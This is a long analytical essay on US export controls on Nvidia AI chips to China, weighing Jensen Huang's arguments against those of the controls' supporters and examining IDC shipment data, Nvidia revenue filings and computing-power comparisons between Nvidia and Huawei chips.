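Huang often describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, then chips, then infrastructure such as data centres, then models, and applications at the top. "America should go compete at every single layer, not just the model layer," he told Fortune in October 2026, as Nusca (2026) reported in *What Nvidia’s CEO told Fortune about China*.

Huang uses the cake to make two points. First, the layers can partly substitute for one another. A country with abundant energy can use less efficient chips, so withholding the best chips holds China back less than it would a country short of power. Second, a ban is unfair to American chipmakers, who lose sales in order to slow the Chinese rivals of American model developers. Huang asked Patel why he wanted one layer to "lose an entire market" for the benefit of another, and complained that the policy was "all for the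 benefit of one company", apparently Anthropic. He considers applications the most important layer because he expects the country that uses AI most to gain most from it. On that view, being first with the best model is worth less than model developers think.

The official purpose of the controls is to keep military and other dangerous capabilities from China, and Patel defended them on those grounds. The second point would be a good objection if they were meant to help American model developers make money. A loss to chipmakers may be justified if the danger is real, but if it isn't, there is little reason for the controls, whichever industry they favour. So the cake argument can't settle the matter without a judgement about how dangerous the models are. Huang thinks people exaggerate the danger, and he called Patel's comparison of AI chips to enriched uranium "a lousy analogy".

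The chip layer was not visibly weakening in 2026 either. Nvidia's revenue rose 85 percent in the year to April without any H200 sales in China. Huang's worry makes more sense if it is about the 2030s, when Huawei might be selling to Nvidia's current customers.

### The Trump administration's version

Officials who agree with Huang have mostly defended a narrower policy of selling China older chips but not the newest ones. In July 2025, when the government decided to let Nvidia's H20 back into China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the chip was only Nvidia's fourth-best, and that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued the same month that selling a less capable Nvidia chip could stop Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market and using it to grow into a global competitor.

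The White House's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, still called for keeping advanced AI computing from foreign adversaries. Officials could support both that goal and chip sales to China as long as there was a chip good enough to win customers from Huawei but too weak to help China catch up.

Keeping a chip in that range is hard. Chinese companies will choose Nvidia only if its chip is better than Huawei's, and a better chip adds more to China's computing power. As Huawei improves, Washington has to allow sales of a stronger chip or give up on the aim. Within five months of Lutnick's remark, the chip on offer had gone from Nvidia's fourth best to its second best, partly because Huawei had improved. The policy can still keep China a generation behind, because Nvidia keeps releasing new chips. But it ties what China may buy to Huawei's progress rather than to a level of computing power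 that officials consider safe.

The administration has also limited China's access to chipmaking equipment, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that those controls were crucial to America's lead. A government can consistently sell chips and withhold the machines that make them, but doing both weakens the case for the sales. If the equipment controls work, Chinese factories can't produce enough chips to replace Nvidia's, so d is low and the sales mostly add to China's total.

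Officials also did not reach their view independently of Nvidia. Nusca notes that Trump's H200 decision came after months of lobbying by Huang, who had met Trump days earlier to discuss export controls. The National (2025) reported that Huang had also asked members of the Senate Banking Committee that same week to remove a provision that would have made sales to China harder.

### Supporters without a chip business

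Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, reaches a similar conclusion without Huang's commercial interest in selling chips. His *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, written after Huang's reinstatement, argues that Washington is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers. Mueller also objects, as Huang rarely does, that controls on computing power can only work if the government keeps extending them to more of the digital economy. The record since 2022 partly supports him. The rules began with a narrow class of chips, and by January 2026 they required Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen their own customers for unauthorised remote access.

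Mueller also asks whether the controls serve consumers and the global public interest, whereas Huang talks about American leadership. But part of Mueller's evidence weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. He points out that Beijing set up a $47 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024 and has steered companies away from Nvidia. If China is determined to make its own chips, American sales are unlikely to stop it, though American controls may speed up the effort.

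Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Huang's approach to a drug dealer's. Nvidia wants to "hook" China, he said on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over them". In the remarks AsiaOne quotes, he does not say that the strategy would work. It might fail because dependence gives Washington power only if Washington might cut off supply, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. A buyer who has been cut off once will want a second supplier, even if the American chips are better.

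The more persuasively Huang argues in Washington that chip sales keep China dependent on American technology, the more reason he gives Beijing to refuse the chips, since Chinese officials can also read what he tells Congress. *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes his aims as broadly the same as those of the lawmakers who want to punish him, because he too wants American technology to set the world's standards.

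### Nvidia's financial interest

Nvidia would make a great deal of money from open access to China. In 2025 Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, which equals about 15 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at the rate of early 2026, though Nvidia would have to share that market with Chinese companies. Its financial interest lies mainly in potential sales, since H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, as EconoTimes reports.

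Critics often respond only by pointing to Huang's business interests. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the Senate hearing that Huang had spent years raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, treats Huang as an unreliable narrator promoting his own business.

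Nvidia would profit from selling to China whether or not the sales held Huawei back, so Huang would probably make this argument even if it were false. That is a good reason to discount what he asserts without evidence, such as his claim of "millions" of Huawei chips. But his interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and people with no stake in Nvidia can measure Huawei's output, the software that Chinese developers use and the chips that other countries buy. Anthropic, which supports the controls, also has an interest, because it competes with Chinese model developers who need chips.

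Huang's concessions don't help him, so they deserve more trust than his predictions. He told Patel that Nvidia's sales would add to China's computing power, which is his opponents' main objection to them.

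## The case for keeping Nvidia chips out of China

Huang's opponents start from the point he conceded to Dwarkesh Patel, that Nvidia's sales add to China's computing power. Many of them consider this nearly decisive, because they think computing power is the one thing Chinese AI developers can't get enough of from domestic suppliers.

### The argument from scarce computing power

Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, made this case to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He said that leading in AI takes energy, talent and computing power, and that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". He acknowledged that China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024 and trains far more scientists and engineers.

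Chinese executives have said much the same. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony from the Washington think tank CSIS with the same title as Chhabra's, quotes him. But the China researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, also have far less capital than their American rivals, and more chips on the market won't help a company that can't pay for them.

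In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that cleverer designs would not make up for Chinese developers' shortage of chips. He was writing in January 2025, after a cheap and capable DeepSeek model had sent Nvidia's shares down about 17 percent. He argued that when training gets cheaper, developers spend the savings on better models rather than buy fewer chips, and that American companies soon adopt whatever methods DeepSeek has found. For example, if American developers have 20 times as many chips as Chinese ones, and a Chinese company finds a way to train a model with a quarter of the computing power, the effective gap falls to five times, then returns to 20 once the Americans copy the method.

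The arithmetic is sound, but a large gap in chips hasn't produced an equally large gap in models. In July 2026 a Chinese open model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Chhabra had told the Senate that Chinese companies make up for their lack of chips partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that does this can stay close behind the leader with far fewer chips, but it would find it harder to take the lead and would still need plenty of chips to serve millions of users.

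An imported chip adds computing power as soon as a company installs it, but making a Chinese replacement requires machines that China can't buy. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China. Chris McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis in December 2025, says that SMIC is therefore stuck at 7 nanometres. He expected Huawei to have no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027.

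*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) concludes that Huawei's output will fall well short of Chinese demand even at its peak, so American chips would add to Chinese ones rather than replace them. That would put d, the share of Nvidia's sales that would otherwise have gone to Chinese chipmakers, close to zero.

The institute also argues that the H200 could still do harm despite its age. It estimates that a Chinese developer could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50 percent higher cost, and it expects the Chinese government to cover some of the difference. It adds that the H200 and Blackwell compete for the same memory and packaging capacity, so sales to China could leave American customers with fewer chips. To prevent this, the January 2026 rule requires the exporter to certify that its sales will not harm any American order.

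Amodei's essay presents export controls as urgent because he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and the United States would have such systems, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have them for a time, and he said they might turn that short lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI. The case is less urgent for anyone who expects slower progress.

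### Why sales might not keep China dependent

Chhabra also responded to Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He said the only addiction the Chinese Communist Party would accept was "other nations' addiction to China's technology", and described its policy as making China independent of foreign supplies while making other countries dependent on Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress likewise expects Beijing to require purchases of Chinese chips whatever Washington does, which would guarantee customers for Huawei.

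David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that China had come to dominate or master solar power, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls. He concluded that looser controls would not prevent China from making its own chips but would "subsidize" the effort. His examples are good evidence that open trade doesn't keep China dependent, but weaker evidence that controls don't speed up its progress, because nobody knows how fast China would have built those industries under an embargo. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's "whole-of-nation" drive for independence in chips as a response to the controls.

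Chhabra and Huang both cite 5G but draw opposite lessons from it. Chhabra says foreign companies filled the gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese companies were strong enough to crowd them out. McGuire makes a similar point about exports. Huawei can spare few chips for data centres abroad while Chinese customers want more than it can make, but if those customers had H200s, Huawei could send more of its own chips overseas. On this view, the ban holds Huawei back abroad, the reverse of what Huang told Fox Business. The argument applies only while Huawei is short of chips.

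If Beijing is so determined to favour Chinese chips, it will also limit how many American ones come in, which weakens the case against sales. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to want large numbers of H200s, noting that Beijing had not restricted them. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more new computing power than it could otherwise make in any year until at least 2028. But the large imports did not happen, and EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions left Nvidia unable to sell even all the H200s it had licences for.

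### Military and intelligence uses

In January 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, he said that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help in getting more out of its H800 chips, and that the People's Liberation Army used DeepSeek's model. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until Washington updated the controls in October 2023. The case shows why licences that forbid an army to use a chip don't reassure critics, since anyone can copy the files of a model trained on that chip.

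Some chips may have reached military researchers more directly. Feith cites a Reuters report that customers of the American server maker Super Micro included two Chinese universities with close ties to the army, both already on a US government list of restricted buyers.

Chhabra's most striking example came from his employer, Anthropic. In September 2025 the company caught what it believed were Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. This is good evidence that such models are dangerous, but the hackers used an American model, so a ban on chip sales to China would not have stopped them.

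The military argument also depends on how many chips China can get. Amodei wrote that he didn't believe the controls were ever meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and an army can do a lot with that many. The argument is therefore strongest for work that needs a frontier model or a huge number of model copies running at once, and weaker for tasks like sorting satellite pictures, which Chinese chips can probably handle already.

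At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Warren said she had never come across an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Huang doesn't want that either, but they disagree about whether commercial sales lead to it.

### Three versions of the policy

The simplest approach is to ban all advanced AI chips. Amodei's 2025 essay called for a ban that would have covered even the H20. A year later, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he said it would be "a big mistake" to ship the H200 and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Soon afterwards, *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay quoted by the stock-market site Finviz, added a seller who boasts that Boeing made the missile casings. This detail effectively mocks the idea that American parts make a rival's power safe.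 But the analogy takes the danger for granted, and companies buy H200s mainly for commercial work.

Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, also talked about chips at the December hearing. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", though he was talking mainly about smuggling and remote access. Huang's argument is most persuasive against a ban on chips alone, which would leave Huawei with less competition at home and free to use whatever chipmaking machines SMIC can still buy. Supporters of such a ban should expect Huawei to win customers, and the ban itself gives them no reason to think Huawei will stop improving.

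Most of the detailed proposals also call for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. By July 2026 Amodei was saying, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Chhabra and Feith want tighter controls on both, as does *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass. Feith argues that finished chips give China computing power now, while the equipment lets it make its own chips later. Chhabra adds that buyers can stockpile or smuggle chips, but would struggle to replace a full set of factory tools.

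Rubio supports restricting equipment exports. He told senators in June 2026 that America's lead "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained", according to an Associated Press article on ABC News. The article doesn't report him calling for a ban on chips, and he serves in an administration that has licensed H200 exports.

Supporters of this second version predict that Huawei will sell everything it can make and still fall further behind. McGuire forecast that the best American chips, about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. But that prediction depends on export controls that have gaps. Feith told the Senate that China was still buying enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers and, through loopholes, from American ones.

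One can also support the equipment controls without supporting the chip ban. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, says allied limits on equipment slow China far more effectively than blanket restrictions on chips, which it says are hastening China's rise.

The third version would let Nvidia sell China chips roughly as good as Huawei's. In 2025, Moolenaar proposed a form of it that would allow chips slightly better than those China can make "at scale", with the limit rising as Chinese chips improved. In Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025), he says this would let American companies "retain market share" and shape software. In his letter to Lutnick that August (House Select Committee on China, 2025), he accepts that selling chips can help keep Chinese companies reliant on American hardware. He therefore agrees with part of Huang's case,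 and his policy implies that Huawei would lose some customers to Nvidia.

Setting the limit would be hard. According to the Institute for Progress, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, which is more than a small margin. The H20 has only about a fifth of the 910C's processing power but about 25 percent more bandwidth. Moolenaar opposed selling the H20 because he thought China couldn't make comparable chips in large enough numbers. He later told Lutnick that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea, according to a House Select Committee on China press release, *Moolenaar* (2025). If so, the 910C hardly counts as a Chinese chip, and the limit would be lower still. What Nvidia could sell would depend heavily on what officials meant by "at scale".

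Moolenaar also wanted to limit China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. The Institute for Progress estimated that without exports or smuggling, China would get only 2 to 5 percent as much new computing power as the United States in 2026. If the cap applied to each year's new chips, it would let China get at least twice that much.

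### Was market share ever the measure?

Huang complained in October 2025 that US policy had "caused America to lose one of the largest markets in the world", as Fortune (2025) reported. Feith's testimony contains the fullest reply. He said the United States should consider more than American chips' share of the Chinese market, because it also wants to lead in cloud services, models and applications around the world. Selling more chips to China could help Chinese companies win those markets. McGuire says the 2022 rules were meant to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. On this view, the United States accepts Nvidia's lost sales in order to slow Chinese AI.

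The record mostly supports defenders of the export controls about the policy's aim. BIS cited weapons and surveillance to justify the 2022 rule, and in 2023 it published a warning that Chinese products would fill the gap but went ahead with new restrictions anyway. It is less clear that officials had accepted the loss of the whole market, since their rules still allowed Nvidia to sell China the A800 and then the H20.

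The reply answers Huang's verdict that the controls failed well, since he was judging them by a goal they didn't have. It doesn't answer his claim that they gave Huawei the market, which could be true even if the policy was working as intended. Supporters of the controls also can't treat Huawei as merely Nvidia's problem, because if Huawei's gains eventually let China make enough good chips, the controls will have failed by the supporters' own measure.

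McGuire and the Institute for Progress argue that Huawei can't get enough chips made to take Nvidia's place. If Chinese companies wanted a million H200s and Chinese chipmakers could add the equivalent of only 150,000, they would be 850,000 short. Chinese chipmakers would then leave most of the vacuum Huang describes unfilled, which contradicts what he told CNA. This can be tested against sales and production data.

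Even so, a company with more customers than chips can charge higher prices, and steady demand encourages its suppliers to build factories. Whether that gives Huawei more and better chips depends on whether SMIC can get the machines to make them. The opponents' answer on Huawei therefore depends more on equipment controls than on the ban on Nvidia's chips, and they say those controls have gaps.

Supporters of the controls can argue that even leaky ones have had a large effect. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, the host, Jordan Schneider, suggests that SMIC would be further along than Intel by now without them, and Chhabra agrees. Nobody can check that directly. The research firm Rhodium Group calls the results of the chip controls "patchy" but says it is probably too early to judge them a failure.

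### Who benefits from the restrictions

Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that give their models away, so it gains if they have more trouble getting chips. It also buys chips, so it benefits if fewer go to China. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the controls were "not a way to duck the competition". In July 2026 he acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield companies like his, and he opposed one, but in the same post he asked for tighter chip controls. Axios reports that Sacks was among those accusing Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business.

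Some facts count against this charge. Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes, so Amodei was attacking the plans of one of his own backers. Anthropic also stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, which Chhabra presented as putting national security ahead of near-term profit. But he then asked Congress and the administration to consider similar limits for the whole industry, which would keep Anthropic's rivals from taking the customers it had turned away.

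Mueller says that AI companies "seeking protection from competition" are encouraging Washington to restrict chip exports. Moolenaar is fairly open that protection is part of the aim. In his August 2025 letter, he warned that even moderately better chips for China would undermine American AI and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The analysts have less money at stake, but some have a record to defend. McGuire worked on technology and national security at the White House under Biden, whose administration wrote the 2022 rules, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. His forecasts are at least specific enough to check against the chips Huawei releases.

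## How much of the Chinese market Nvidia lost, and who gained it

Jensen Huang has put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at about 95 percent before the export controls, 50 percent in May 2025 and zero in October 2025. In May 2026 he said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market. Estimates of AI accelerator shipments by the market research firm IDC show a smaller loss, with Nvidia still China's largest supplier in the first half of 2026.

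### IDC's count

*2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives the fullest summary of an IDC report that Reuters saw in October 2026. According to the report, suppliers shipped about 2.008 million AI accelerators in China from January to June 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, or 34 percent, down 44 percent from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent, up from somewhat more than 300,000.

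The other suppliers are much smaller. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports market shares of 7 percent for T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, 5 percent for Cambricon, 4 percent for Baidu's Kunlunxin and 3 percent for Hygon. Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper that also saw the data, reports in *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) that T-Head shipped 133,000 chips and that the next four companies, the last of them Moore Threads, shipped between 50,000 and 100,000 each. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than they had a year earlier.

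IDC's growth rates imply the size of the market a year earlier. It counted 991,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the flexible kind of accelerator that Nvidia makes, 26 percent fewer than in the first half of 2025. It also counted 1.016 million accelerators of other kinds, including Huawei's, nearly 80 percent more than a year earlier. The market in the first half of 2025 was therefore about 1.34 million GPUs and 0.57 million other accelerators, or 1.9 million in total. Nvidia's 44 percent fall implies that it had shipped about 1.21 million of these, or 64 percent.

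For 2025 as a whole, IDC counted about 4 million cards, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Nvidia shipped roughly 2.2 million (55 percent), Chinese companies 1.65 million (41 percent) and AMD most of the rest. Huawei accounted for 812,000 of the Chinese total. Subtracting the first half of the year gives a rough figure for the second:

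| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All suppliers | 1.9 million | 2.1 million | 2.0 million |
| Nvidia | 1.21 million (64%) | 1.0 million (47%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | over 300,000 (at least 16%) | up to 510,000 (24%) | 572,000 (28%) |

IDC may have revised its 2025 figures between the two reports, so the middle column is the least reliable. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim to an interviewer in October 2025, reported by Ma, that Nvidia was "100% out of China". Nvidia's chips made up almost half of IDC's count at the time. Huang's claim was closer to the truth for licensed sales of new AI chips. Washington had granted some H20 licences that August, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million under them.

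The 95 percent is harder to check, partly because Huang has dated it in different ways. In 2025 he said it was Nvidia's share when President Biden took office in January 2021. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* he gives it as the share "before the export control banned Nvidia out of China". If he meant before the H20 ban of April 2025, the figure is far too high, because by his own account Nvidia's share was down to 50 percent a month later. (IDC's data suggest that he understated the share then, too.) If he meant before October 2022, 95 percent is plausible, but in that case much of the decline came while Nvidia could still sell China the A800, the H800 or the H20.

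Between early 2025 and early 2026, Nvidia's half-yearly shipments fell by about 530,000 chips, while its competitors' combined shipments rose by about 640,000. The competitors therefore made up for the drop, at least in number of chips. Huawei accounted for at most 270,000 of the increase, or about 42 percent, and most of the rest came from smaller Chinese companies. Huang was right to mention these companies, and headlines that named Huawei as the only winner left out more than half of the increase.

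### Forecasts for the whole of 2026

Other firms give Nvidia a smaller share than IDC does. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a June 2026 forecast by the Taipei research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers would have 21 percent of China's AI server market that year. Chinese chip suppliers would have 56 percent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would make up the other 23 percent. TrendForce also reported a forecast by the investment bank Bernstein that Nvidia's share would fall to around 8 percent and Huawei's would rise above 50 percent. The bank Morgan Stanley expected China to make 45 percent of its AI chips in 2026, 68 percent in 2027 and 95 percent in 2030, according to Southern Metropolis Daily.

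| Firm | What the share covers | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC | Nvidia's share of accelerators shipped | 55% | – |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of the AI chip market | about 40% | about 8% |
| TrendForce | All foreign suppliers' share of the AI server market | 34% | 21% |
| Morgan Stanley | AI chips that China does not make itself | 65% | 55% |

The firms' estimates for 2025 differ almost as much as those for 2026, even though 2025 was over when they published. TrendForce's 34 percent for all foreign suppliers is well below IDC's 55 percent for Nvidia alone, probably because the firms count different things. A share of servers differs from a share of chips, because one server can hold eight or more accelerators, and a share of spending differs from both. Comparing IDC's 55 percent for 2025 with Bernstein's 8 percent for 2026 would therefore be a misleading way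 to measure Nvidia's decline.

IDC expected total shipments to grow by 19 percent in 2026, to about 4.8 million. Bernstein's forecast of an 8 percent share for Nvidia would be about 380,000 of those, but Nvidia had shipped 678,000 by the end of June. Even if it shipped nothing more, it would finish the year with 14 percent. By IDC's figures, Bernstein's forecast could therefore no longer come true as a share of shipments, though it still could as a share of spending.

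IDC also expected GPU shipments to fall by only 9 percent in 2026 as a whole, after a 26 percent fall in the first half. For that to happen, shipments in the second half would have to be higher than in the second half of 2025. Those GPUs would not necessarily be Nvidia's, because Hygon and Moore Threads also make GPUs.

### Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers

Nvidia's revenue breakdown by country makes its sales in China hard to isolate. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, the company switched from sorting sales by shipping destination to sorting them by the headquarters of the direct customer, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The direct customer is the company that buys from Nvidia itself, often a server maker or a distributor. The China figure would therefore include chips that a Hong Kong server maker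 puts in machines it sells in Europe, but exclude chips in machines that a Taiwanese server maker sells in Shanghai.

On this basis China and Hong Kong brought in $12.3 billion in the year that ended in January 2024, $25.0 billion in the next and $19.7 billion in the one after, according to *Segment Information*, a note in Nvidia's annual report. The quarterly filings show when the money stopped coming in:

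| Period ended | Revenue from customers based in China or Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Hopper data-centre sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 April 2025 (quarter) | $9.66 billion | 22% | $4.6 billion |
| 27 July 2025 (quarter) | $3.99 billion | 9% | none |
| 25 January 2026 (two quarters) | $6.03 billion | 5% | about $0.06 billion |
| 26 April 2026 (quarter) | $4.55 billion | 6% | none |
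| 26 July 2026 (quarter) | $7.88 billion | 8% | under $0.9 billion |

Lost H20 sales account for $4.6 billion of the $5.7 billion fall in revenue from Chinese customers between the first two quarters in the table. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the July quarter, though it sold some of its H20 stock elsewhere.

More surprisingly, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers recovered in 2026, reaching $7.88 billion in the July quarter. That was more than its quarterly average in the year to January 2025, when it could sell the H20 freely. Licensed Hopper chips made up less than $0.9 billion of the total, so at least $7 billion came from other sales. The total includes graphics cards, networking equipment and products Chinese-owned companies bought for use abroad. Nvidia warns in the filing that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the direct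 customer's headquarters, so the $7 billion worth of products did not necessarily go to China.

Chinese customers spent only 9 percent less with Nvidia in the half-year to July 2026 than in the same period of 2025, which complicates the idea that Nvidia lost the Chinese market. Their share of its revenue fell from 15 percent to 7 percent mainly because revenue from all other customers roughly doubled.

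The Hopper column is the fairest test of what Huang said in May because it covers only shipments to China of the AI chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. Nvidia reported that it had held licences for "small amounts" of H200s since February 2026 and had earned nothing from them. So on 20 May, "largely conceded" was, if anything, an understatement for this part of the business.

That changed within months. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. This was about half of what the H20 had earned in early 2025, and 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. It was 19 percent of the Chinese market, based on Huang's valuation of $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter.

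The sales also show that Nvidia's forecasts are a poor guide to its revenue in China. In August Nvidia had assumed it would earn nothing from data-centre computing chips there in that same quarter. Investors who took Huang's advice "to expect nothing" as a prediction would have been wrong by $2.4 billion. Nvidia leaves China out of its forecasts because it can't predict what the two governments will allow.

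### What were the 678,000 chips?

Licensed sales account for very few of the Nvidia chips that IDC counted for the first half of 2026. Nvidia made no licensed sales in the quarter to April, and less than $0.9 billion worth in the quarter to July. If each chip sold for $20,000, which is probably low for an H200, that would be at most 45,000 chips, or 7 percent of IDC's figure. Some of those would have shipped in July, after the period IDC counted.

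The puzzle also extends to the second half of 2025, when IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about a million accelerators in China, though its H20 revenue there was about $60 million. Any explanation has to account for about 1.7 million chips over a year. According to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300. Nvidia is not allowed to sell those two Blackwell chips to China.

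Old stock is the most innocent explanation, and it could account for part of the 2025 figure but probably little of the 2026 one. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to a server maker or distributor, and IDC might record the same chip months later, when it reaches a data centre in a finished server. Chinese companies had good reason to stock up before April 2025. But 1.7 million chips is more than IDC counted for Nvidia in the first half of that year, and it seems unlikely that so many sat in warehouses while Chinese AI companies were short of computing power.

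IDC may also have counted weaker Nvidia products. Nvidia sells graphics and workstation cards, some of which need no licence for China, and companies can run AI models on servers fitted with them. Nvidia's report that it shipped no Hopper products to China in the quarter to April 2026 did not cover these cards, and Chinese customers spent $4.55 billion on other Nvidia products in that quarter. But there is a limit to how much this can explain. At an assumed $8,000 each, 678,000 workstation cards would cost $5.4 billion. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from PCs, games consoles, workstations and similar devices was $13.6 billion in the half-year to July. If Nvidia booked the cards there, cards for servers in China would have made up 40 percent of that revenue.

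Restricted chips that entered China without a licence could also explain the gap between IDC's count and Nvidia's accounts. IDC doesn't mention the B200 or B300, so its count could include them. Nvidia's filings would not show these chips as sales to China, because the direct customer would be a company elsewhere. This explanation fits the gap very well, but that isn't evidence that unlicensed chips entered China on this scale. Estimates of diversion come from other kinds of data.

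IDC might instead have included chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. Customers based in China spent at least $7 billion on other Nvidia products in the July quarter. However, the summaries of IDC's report all describe shipments in China, which makes this explanation less likely.

IDC may also have overcounted Nvidia's chips. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's market share in China was hard to measure, but that Ascend had probably overtaken it in the data Huawei could collect. Xu has an obvious interest in claiming the lead, but his caution about the data seems fair. IDC would only have to be overcounting Nvidia's chips by about 19 percent for Huawei to be ahead.

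The accelerators seem most likely to have been a mixture of workstation cards and restricted chips, with some old stock in 2025. Neither IDC nor Nvidia has published the proportions, which matter a great deal because a workstation card and a B300 each count as one accelerator.

### Units, revenue and computing power

A share of units shows how many of the chips that Chinese companies install come from each maker. That bears on Huang's worry about developers, since someone has to write software for each chip. A share of revenue shows who gets the money to design the next generation. A share of computing power shows whose chips supply the most computing power, which matters most to officials who want to limit what Chinese AI can do. In early 2026, Nvidia had 34 percent of units but almost no licensed revenue, and its share of computing power depends on what kinds of chips the 678,000 were.

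Suppose that every Huawei chip was an Ascend 910C, and that Nvidia's chips were either all H20s or all H200s. The H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, and the H200 has 15,832. The Institute for Progress puts the H200 about 32 percent above the 910C, which gives the 910C a TPP of about 12,000. An H20 therefore has about 0.20 times the TPP of a 910C, and an H200 has about 1.32 times.

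| | Chips | Computing power, in 910Cs | Share of the two companies' total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei, all 910Cs | 572,000 | 572,000 | – |
| Nvidia, all H20s | 678,000 | 134,000 | 19% |
| Nvidia, all H200s | 678,000 | 895,000 | 61% |

If Nvidia's chips were all H20s, Huawei supplied more than four times as much computing power as Nvidia, despite shipping fewer chips. If they were all H200s, Nvidia supplied more than 1.5 times as much as Huawei. The two companies would have supplied equal amounts if H200s made up about 58 percent of Nvidia's chips. Neither extreme is realistic, given how few H200s Nvidia had licences to sell, but IDC's unit count can't narrow the range between them.

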